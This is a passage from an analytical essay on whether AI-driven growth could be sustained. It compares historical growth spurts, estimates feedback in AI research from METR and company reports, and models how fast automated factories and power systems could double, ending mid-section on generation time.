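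Disease may explain much of this prosperity. In *Economic Impact and Consequences of the Plagues on the Medieval Middle East*, Pamuk (2020) summarizes research with Maya Shatzmiller on the plague that began in the sixth century. The plague killed a large share of the population and kept returning, so labour was scarce and wages stayed high for a long time. Incomes raised this way should fall as the population recovers, unlike those raised by self-reinforcing growth. The rival explanation for its end is political conflict. Civil war and revolts from the 860s onwards damaged southern Iraq's irrigation system and cost the state much of its tax revenue. The surviving wage records are too scattered to show which explanation is right or to give a reliable growth rate.

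| Case | Main period of growth | Doublings of income per person | Doublings of total output | Proposed reasons for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland | 1540s–1640s | 0.6, all before 1600 | 2 | One-time shift complete; population; peat running short; foreign rivals |
| Greek city-states | 800–300 BCE | About 1 | More than 4 | Loss of self-government; war; emigration |
| Northern Song China | 960–1127 | No clear trend | Perhaps 1 | Invasion; cheap labour; later trade bans |
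| Abbasid caliphate | About 750–950 | Unknown | Unknown | Population recovery; civil war; failing irrigation |

### Shrinking less often

Goldstone thinks societies usually kept most of what they gained during an efflorescence. Broadberry (2020), in a reply also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, objects that if this had been normal, incomes would have risen through most of world history. In Italy, incomes rose after the Black Death killed much of the population, then fell back as the population recovered. In Britain, they leveled off until the next spurt of growth. Japan similarly grew from 1450 to 1600, leveled off, and grew again in the eighteenth century. It later became the first Asian country to industrialize.

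In *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, Broadberry and Wallis (2025) find that long-run performance has generally improved because economies came to shrink less often and less severely, not because they grew faster in good years. In their 2017 working paper, they report that growth in those years has typically slowed.

An economy that grows by 3 percent in half of all years and shrinks by 3 percent in the other half stays about the same size over time. If it shrinks in only one year out of ten, it grows by about 2.4 percent a year on average and doubles in 29 years. Even if its growth in good years fell to 2 percent, it would still double in about 47 years.

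In the published paper, Broadberry and Wallis attribute the improvement to new technology, changes in population, the shift of workers between industries, and government policies that stabilize the economy. In the working paper, they listed changes in how often wars occurred instead of stabilization policy. In both versions, they regard institutions as the deeper cause.

How long a period of growth lasts depends on how its end is defined. Income per person in England rose by 135 percent between the 1270s and the 1750s, but it would have risen by only 12 percent without the growth of 1350–1400 and 1650–1700. These are two separate fifty-year episodes if an episode ends whenever growth stops, but part of a single rise that began in the fourteenth century and is still going if it ends only when the gains disappear.

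Small setbacks matter less when growth is fast. At 1 percent a year, a 3 percent fall in output wipes out three years of growth, while at 30 percent a year it wipes out about six weeks. The lesson about avoiding setbacks therefore applies to very fast AI-driven growth only if the setbacks are also much larger, such as a war that destroys chip factories.

### When British growth became sustained

England's growth spurt after 1650 looked much like an efflorescence. Goldstone attributes it to a boom in exports of lighter woollen cloth while the population was falling slightly. Growth slowed sharply once the shift into textiles was complete, but it did not stop, even though the population was growing again.

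In Broadberry's view, modern growth starts when population and incomes rise together. He estimates that British income per person rose by 0.19 percent a year between 1700 and the 1750s, then by 0.44 percent a year until the early 1800s. Goldstone suspects that the national accounts overstate food production after 1750, and dates the start of sustained growth to about 1800. Broadberry calculates that even with Goldstone's lower farm output, income per person would have grown by 0.2 percent a year in the second half of the 1700s, while the population grew by 0.77 percent a year.

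Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put the start of productivity growth in England earlier, at 1600. They separate the effect of better production methods from that of plague, which raised wages by making workers scarce. Before 1600, wages rose when the population fell and fell when it recovered, as they would if methods had not changed. After 1600, England could support more people at a given wage, so its methods must have improved.

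The table compares their estimates with those of the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, which Goldstone cites.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (Crafts and Mills) | Before 1663 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| | 1663–1707 | 0.74% | 94 years |
| | 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 257 years |
| | After 1822 | Over 1% | Under 70 years |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | Before 1600 | Zero | None |
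| | 1600–1800 | 0.2% | 350 years |
| | 1810–1860 | 0.5% | 142 years |

The two sets of estimates differ partly because one measures productivity and the other measures income per person. Productivity can improve while income per person stagnates if a growing population has to share a fixed amount of land. Both sets show that early sustained growth was extremely slow. In the two centuries after 1600, productivity rose by just under half, less than income per person had risen in Holland in fifty years.

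English productivity was rising almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and more than a century before the first steam engines pumped out mines, so neither could have started that rise. Steam's measured contribution stayed tiny until 1830.

### Coal as an escape from the shortage of land

To explain why British growth did not fade, E. A. Wrigley starts with how land limited earlier economies. Nearly all heat came from wood, and most mechanical work came from people and animals, who needed food and fodder. Wood, food and fodder all required land, so growth in any industry increased the demand for it. As land became scarce, their prices rose and growth slowed.

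Coal removed much of this limit. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), Wrigley calculated that replacing Britain's coal in 1800 with firewood would have taken about 11 million acres of woodland, more than a third of the area of England and Wales. By 1850, it would have taken about one and a half times the area of the two countries combined.

Consistent with this argument, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the declining importance of land explains much of the faster growth of output during the Industrial Revolution, and that faster productivity growth explains less of it. If land earns half of all income and its area is fixed, doubling the number of workers and machines raises output by about 41 percent. If land earns a tenth, output rises by about 87 percent. An economy of mines and factories could therefore support more people without the sharp fall in incomes that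 had followed earlier population growth.

But having fuel was not enough. Holland had peat, which is also a stored fuel, though less of it. Song ironworks burned coal, and Londoners had heated their homes with it long before industrialization. Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap energy gave Britain an economic reason to use coal in new ways, since machines that saved labour and burned fuel paid there first. By his calculation, the jenny, an early spinning machine, returned 38 percent a year in Britain but only 2.5 percent in France. Later improvements made such machines profitable in countries with lower wages and more expensive fuel. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute the claim that British wages were high, since they found that hand spinners there earned very little.

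### Knowledge of why techniques work

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on sustained growth, doubts that cheap coal could have kept invention going. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Smiths made steel for many centuries before French chemists showed in the 1780s that its carbon content distinguished it from other iron. Without such understanding, craftsmen had to find improvements by trial and error, and each new technique soon stopped improving.

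Mokyr argues that this changed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as natural philosophers, instrument makers and manufacturers began to exchange results. Better theories helped them choose which experiments to try, and better instruments from the workshops helped them improve the theories.

This account works best for the nineteenth century. Inventors of the first spinning machines needed mechanical skill but little science, and a cotton boom alone could have faded as the Dutch shipping boom did. Instead, growth in income per person rose above 1 percent a year after 1822, as engineers and chemists improved one industry after another. The theory is harder to test than Wrigley's because nobody can measure understanding as easily as tons of coal. Broadberry and Zhai use records of famous scientists and apprenticeships as indicators of technological innovation. They find that British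 productivity grew continuously from the mid-seventeenth century, but similar timing cannot show that science caused this growth.

Goldstone's 2002 article combines the two accounts. He argues that engines powered by fossil fuels, experimental science and a large number of educated craftsmen came together only in Britain. Because Britain is the only case, historians can't tell how far growth would have got with just one of these. Coal better explains why scarce land did not stop British growth, while useful knowledge better explains why new inventions kept coming after the first machines had spread. On Mokyr's account, growth driven by AI would last longer if AI helped people discover why techniques work than if it only refined existing techniques.

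### Thin data and hindsight

The contrast between Britain and the economies whose growth ended earlier may partly reflect how historians estimate output. They can add up the output of many industries for Holland and England, but for Italy, Spain and several other countries they mostly infer it from wages, prices and the size of towns. For England, this indirect method gives growth in income per person of about 50 percent between 1250 and 1820, while the direct method gives 150 percent. Van Zanden and Bolt conclude that the usual figures probably understate growth in Italy and China. A comparison of incomes in 1427 also found Tuscany much poorer, relative to England and Holland, than the standard series implies, so Italy may have stagnated less than it seems.

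The choice of cases is a deeper problem. As Ober notes, Goldstone's definition of an efflorescence includes both the rise and the fall, so we can't infer how likely growth was to end from the fact that every efflorescence did. To estimate that risk, historians would need a list of all periods of frontier growth, chosen without regard to what came next. Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude called their history of the Dutch Republic *The First Modern Economy*, and if Holland had industrialized in 1700, its Golden Age would probably now count as the beginning of modern growth.

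Britain would have been just as easy to misjudge in 1750. Its seventeenth-century growth spurt had ended more than forty years earlier, and income per person was growing at only about a third of its pace during the spurt. An economist who had perfect figures and knew Dutch history would have had good reason to expect stagnation.

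## Whether feedback in AI research is strong enough to sustain itself

Economists can now roughly estimate whether each invention makes the next one easier, which an observer in 1750 could not measure. They compare how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into it. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors made the standard estimates for the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then divided the technology's yearly percentage growth by that number and called the result research productivity.

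Research productivity is constant if a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate. It fell in almost every case studied. In the whole American economy it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year, and in computer chips it fell by nearly 7 percent a year.

By this measure chips did slightly worse than the wider economy, but their β is much lower, because β is the fall in research productivity divided by the progress made over the same years. For chips, research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent, which gives a β of 0.2. For the economy, research productivity fell by 5 percent a year while total factor productivity grew by only about 1.6 percent, which gives a β of about 3.1.

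Part of the gap comes from the choice of unit. If a chip needs eight times as many transistors to be twice as useful, usefulness grows a third as fast as transistor count, and β is 0.6 instead of 0.2. The same problem arises with AI, where progress could be measured by cheaper training, higher test scores or the ability to complete longer tasks.

### A test with three measurements

Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of this problem by following a gain all the way round the loop. AI research sustains its own acceleration if

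return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term in the condition is an elasticity. The unit of capability cancels out because capability is the result in one term and the cause in another. The condition assumes that the company hires nobody and buys no chips. It describes the software loop from the linked-technology model, but uses an estimate of how much AI helps researchers now instead of assuming that AI does all their work.

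The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, meaning that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. This calculation is valid only while progress is steady, and progress would stop being steady under a strong feedback loop.

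They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past models trained with ten times as much compute have scored about 15 points higher. If better algorithms have the same effect as extra compute, raising the score by one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15 percent better. With a return of 1, that takes 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research output by 15 percent.

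The effect of capability on research effort is the hardest term to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining loop needs.

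Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed a wider group of technical workers and got answers of 1.4 to 2 times, though it warned that people find such quantitative questions hard to answer accurately. A twofold gain would be only 4 percent a point. Research also depends on experiments, so making researchers four times as productive raises research output less than fourfold.

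But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably grown. If each of the first eight points had added 4 percent, each of the last eight would have had to add 14 percent to reach a fourfold gain. In that case, the loop would have been close to the threshold even though the average was well below it.

### How firm is the result?

The result depends just as heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The table gives the result for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the growth of research effort and the 9 percent figure unchanged. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

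| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All training | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All training | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop already sustains itself. But research effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, in which case the return is lower, because the same progress took more effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

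*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of returns in three areas of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. Combined with the 9 percent figure, these estimates would put the strength of the loop between 0.68 and 1.07.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate how much capability helps research. A company that spends its money well should spend more on running AI researchers if they contribute more. The effect of one extra point of capability is the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies that would be worth as much as that point. Older data suggest that this increase is 15 to 30 percent. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30 percent, and all of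 it if the figure is 15 percent.

No company publishes that share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. Their view is hard to reconcile with the 9 percent figure, which would require a share of at least 29 percent. The engineers may have overestimated their gains, or the older data may understate how much a better model is worth when it works as an agent.

Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about feedback in AI research by publishing what they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024, and they know companies' total staff but not how many do research. A randomized trial that gave some researchers a better model than others would directly measure how much better models increase research output, an estimate that is still missing.

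### Do faster researchers need more chips?

AI can write code faster, but researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If researchers and chips are strong complements, extra AI labour will soon add little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as relative costs changed from 2014 to 2024. In the simpler version of their economic model, the elasticity was about 2.6, meaning that one could easily replace the other. In the other version, experiments had to grow along with the largest AI models, because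 researchers may learn little about a large model by testing a small one. The elasticity was then close to zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra chips.

These results conflict, and data on four companies cannot show which version is right. The answer depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small experiments, and they might get better at it. In a 2025 essay, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill called for direct tests. A company could, for example, give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

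Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that AI labour at Anthropic has grown rapidly without a matching acceleration in computing power, yet progress has roughly doubled in speed. This rules out the most extreme view, that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is near zero. But computing power may still limit progress later. With an elasticity of 0.75, and labour and computing equally important at the start, ten times as much labour raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while unlimited labour raises it only eightfold.

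Training compute could also become a limit, because many past improvements in algorithms worked best in very large models. In the extreme case, a company that could not train larger models would gain nothing from further discoveries of this kind until it had more chips. But such discoveries may have been common only because companies bought more chips every year and looked for methods that suited their growing supply. If so, researchers with a fixed supply might find other methods.

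### What testers and companies reported in late 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the capabilities index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

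Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team guessed AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it and saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

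Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because progress also depends on chips for training and experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The speed-up would have to keep increasing to maintain the new pace, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

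METR's other main measure is the length of the tasks that AI can do, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length at which models succeed half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier update, had already calculated the same rate, so the newer data show very fast growth but no clear further acceleration. The post also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, took up a large share of computing.

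The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied several assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, although the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear what a doubling means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

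The tasks that matter most for the feedback loop are also less tidy than the ones in the test. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's.

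Google DeepMind's account differed from METR's findings at Anthropic. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing and investment. But at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

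The two statements may not contradict each other. In that article, recursive self-improvement covers any help that AI gives scientists in designing, training and debugging its successors. That help could be large and still only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The October figures are stronger evidence about pace than the chief's remark, which came with no measurements. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. But the October figures describe an earlier period, and Google's experience may have changed since.

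### Why a doubled pace is not proof

Even if AI research has doubled in speed, the loop may be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose its strength is one half and the company keeps adding researchers and chips at its usual rate. Every 1 percent of progress from those additions brings another half a percent through better AI, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. Progress eventually becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace. If the company stopped adding researchers and chips, progress would gradually fade.

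A loop of strength s below one eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s). Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate of 0.56 gives a multiplier of 2.3, which is close to METR's finding at Anthropic. That finding is therefore consistent with a loop below the threshold, but a loop above it would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated, so a single measurement of speed is not enough to distinguish them.

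AI research has been gaining both people and money quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Some of this growth is part of a wider feedback loop, since better AI earns more money to buy chips. But outside investors still provide most of the companies' budgets, so the growth they fund depends on what they expect.

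Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising while staff and computing grew no faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's record already shows this. The company's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability, but he thinks its unreleased models rule this out. His evidence covers about a year at one company. A chip shortage would be a more decisive test, because a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating despite the shortage.

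Davidson sees METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate without more computing power. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which temporarily made progress easier regardless of who did the research. He also expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even if the loop stays below the threshold. In that case, the fast phase would last as long as companies could keep expanding, which could be many years.

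### Signs in the wider economy

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* follows twelve American statistics that should change if AI starts to cause explosive growth. Three come from a list the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021, when he concluded that an economic singularity was not near. For each indicator, the Stanford team fits a trend to data that mostly begin in 1997 and end in 2019, then simulates how the series would normally fluctuate around its 2010 level. A value above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95 percent as strong evidence.

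In mid-2026 the team saw no decisive evidence of takeoff:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

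Five of the twelve signs are positive, but two or three would be expected by chance. Both strong signs also continue trends that began before modern AI. The method compares them with their 2010 levels, so a share that has simply kept rising since then will eventually count as strong evidence. Computing equipment's share has only returned to where it was in the early 2000s, just after an earlier investment boom.

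The neutral indicators are more useful to watch. Companies can buy a lot of software and equipment in an ordinary boom, but feedback that had reached the wider economy should keep raising the growth rates of both output and total factor productivity. Real interest rates might rise earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save.

One of the supply-chain measures is closest to the feedback loop. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes, across all suppliers, to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital instead of to workers. At 100 percent, machines would be making more machines without any human labour. In mid-2026 the share was flat or falling slightly, so there was no sign yet that electronics production was becoming less dependent on people.

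## How fast factories, power and chips can multiply, and where physical limits lie

If machines could make more machines without human workers, growth would depend on how quickly they could copy themselves. Construction delays and energy shortages might keep growth slow from the start. Or growth might be very fast until it reached a distant limit, such as the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth. Physical limits could affect how long each doubling takes, how many doublings there are, or both.

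Binder estimates the speed in a 2026 series of essays called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production, driven by robots and factories that build more robots and factories. The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

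### The fastest rate at which an economy can copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests all its output. At that rate every industry grows at the same pace, because an industry that fell behind would eventually hold back the others.

Suppose that an economy has only two industries, one making machines and the other generating electricity, and that machines never wear out. For every machine it makes in a year, a factory needs one machine already installed and half a unit of electricity. A power plant needs two installed machines for every unit of electricity it generates in a year. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in its factories and 50 units of electricity, which take another 100 machines in power plants. The economy then has 200 machines in total and makes 100 a year,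 so it can grow by 50 percent a year and double in about 17 months.

No other split of the 200 machines allows steady growth that fast. With 150 in factories and 50 in power plants, there is only enough electricity to make 50 machines a year. The owners would have to put every new machine into power plants for about 13 months before all the factories could run.

Real economies can't grow like this because new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder therefore replaces the workers in each industry with robots and computing, which the economy has to produce like any other equipment. Both are cheap. A $30,000 robot working almost around the clock does work that would cost about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces more than a hundred workers.

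With 2017 data for 398 American industries, the maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year. Compounded continuously, that rate raises output by 75 percent in one year and doubles it in about 15 months. The mix of industries would be very different from today's, with construction and machinery making up 37 percent of output instead of 6 percent. The figures describe physical production, not GDP, because full automation would change prices too much for today's dollars to be a useful measure.

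The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds more realistic assumptions.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing replace workers, at their estimated cost | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 16 months | 12 months |
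| Buildings and equipment take time to build and deliver | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The delays in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Delays slow growth because the machines that start work today were made when the economy was smaller. In the two-industry example, a one-year delay would cut growth from 50 to 35 percent a year. If the economy could otherwise grow by 200 percent a year, the same delay would cut that to 85 percent. Better machines therefore help less and less unless construction gets faster too. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, but most factories take one to two years.

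Consumption has the largest effect in the table. Under a standard model of how much people choose to save, it roughly halves the growth rate. Rivalry between countries might push saving higher, because a country that reinvested everything would, after about two years, produce twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested half.

Replacing fossil fuels would also slow growth. By the time the economy had quadrupled, it would have used up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. With plants running day and night, switching to solar panels and batteries would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, so output would double in 18 months instead of 11. With nuclear power it would double in about 17 months. The solar figure is based on four hours of battery storage, which would not last a night,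 so an economy running on solar power alone would probably grow more slowly.

### The slow first doubling

Today's economy is like the example with too few power plants. It makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, and it has hardly any robots. Binder modelled the transition with 71 industries, holding consumption at today's level and sending investment wherever it would speed up growth most. The table shows how many years energy output takes to reach each multiple of today's level.

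| Energy output | Today's working hours | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes less than two years in both cases, and the third is even faster. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy takes the longest to double because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment.

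Delays and consumption slow early growth further. If new capacity takes half a year to come into use and people invest half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running day and night, and the second takes another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30 percent of output invested, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Investing more than about 70 percent hardly speeds this up, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster.

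Hesitant investors would delay the process less than might be expected. In a simpler calculation, output doubles after about five years if the old economy invests 13 percent of GDP a year in the automated part, and after about twelve years if it invests only 0.1 percent. Because the automated part grows exponentially, investing less than a hundredth as much delays the doubling by only about seven years.

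Physical constraints therefore slow the phase early, but only for a few years. Three doublings of energy output in under eight years would still be very fast. By comparison, China's income per person doubled 3.8 times in 33 years during the longest post-war boom.

Chips may be a tighter constraint than the tables suggest. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only half a percent of output. That share depends on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, a $425,000 server would replace barely more than one worker. Davidson and colleagues also expect chip production to have the longest delays of the three feedback loops in AI. Companies could compensate by building extra chip factories early, but they would have to foresee the need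 by years.

### Better methods and smaller machines

These figures assume the production methods of 2017, when humans did the work, and Binder thinks this makes the estimates too low. Factories without people need no offices or canteens. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year would soon outgrow a machine built to last 30 years.

Some old methods would also become attractive again. In 1947 American industry used more workers and less equipment per unit of output, and the maximum growth rate calculated from that year's tables is more than twice the 2017 rate. By combining these changes, Binder gets a doubling time of four to eight months with existing or past technology. This range is less reliable than the 15-month figure because it combines several uncertain gains.

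Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes an explosion in three stages, starting with AI directing human workers. They think this first stage might raise physical output about tenfold, or a little over three doublings. They assume that workers become twice as productive, that firms become three times as well organized, and that office workers moving to manual jobs double the manual workforce. The assumption about organization looks optimistic. In American manufacturing, plants near the top produce about 50 percent more than average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of that gap.

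Robots then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and the factories that make them would at first double in about a year, which is close to Binder's figure. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or less if factories ran day and night. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

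They expect this stage to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling each time the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. After these nine doublings, which take a little over five years, the number of robots would be doubling every six weeks.

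In the last stage, very small machines do the building, because small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time. The comparison is loose because rats find their food ready-made, while a self-copying industry would also have to build mines, power lines and chip factories.

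Energy supply sets a firmer limit. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, solar power cannot double in less than about eight months without energy from elsewhere. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore looks for the power system that can be built fastest. Its solar panels are thin plastic films that robots would roll out on the ground and replace after a year. The whole system, including batteries, long power lines and the factories that make all these parts, could double in about 16 days.

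The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet produces at scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Robots and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels, so they might double more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* describes this design as the only known public example of exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, so there is little to compare it with.

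### Demand, regulation and the chance of full automation

Growth also requires demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everybody the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which is over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new wants or on rivalry between states. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival, and much of that could be weapons. Rivalry is a plausible motive, but this is a prediction about politics, and input-output tables provide no evidence for it. If demand levelled off at 30 times today's output, the phase would end after about five doublings.

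Ordinary regulation would slow growth without stopping it. If permits and construction together kept the resources in each new building idle for two years, output would still double in 17 months, assuming plants ran day and night and there were no other delays. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, also covers why competition would make restraint unstable. If one country banned automated factories, others could build them and collect the profits. That argument is weaker for advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments that agreed to limit an industrial explosion could start with those companies.

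The doubling times assume that robots can do most physical work. They help in estimating how long a phase would last once robots can, but not whether or when that will happen. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post that shares the interview, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder largely accepts the distinction. The series treats the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and allows that this may be right. In August 2026 Binder also judged that AI systems were not close to doing everything a skilled employee can do. Binder's reply that displaced workers could do the remaining tasks covers a few exceptions, but would not help if robots stayed clumsy at most manual work.

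### Why acceleration ends when the loop stops getting shorter

AI research may hit a limit on speed long before it hits a limit on capability. Ord argues that its acceleration depends on generation time, which is how long one turn of the feedback loop takes. Smooth growth equations leave this time out, which amounts to assuming that improvements feed back instantly.

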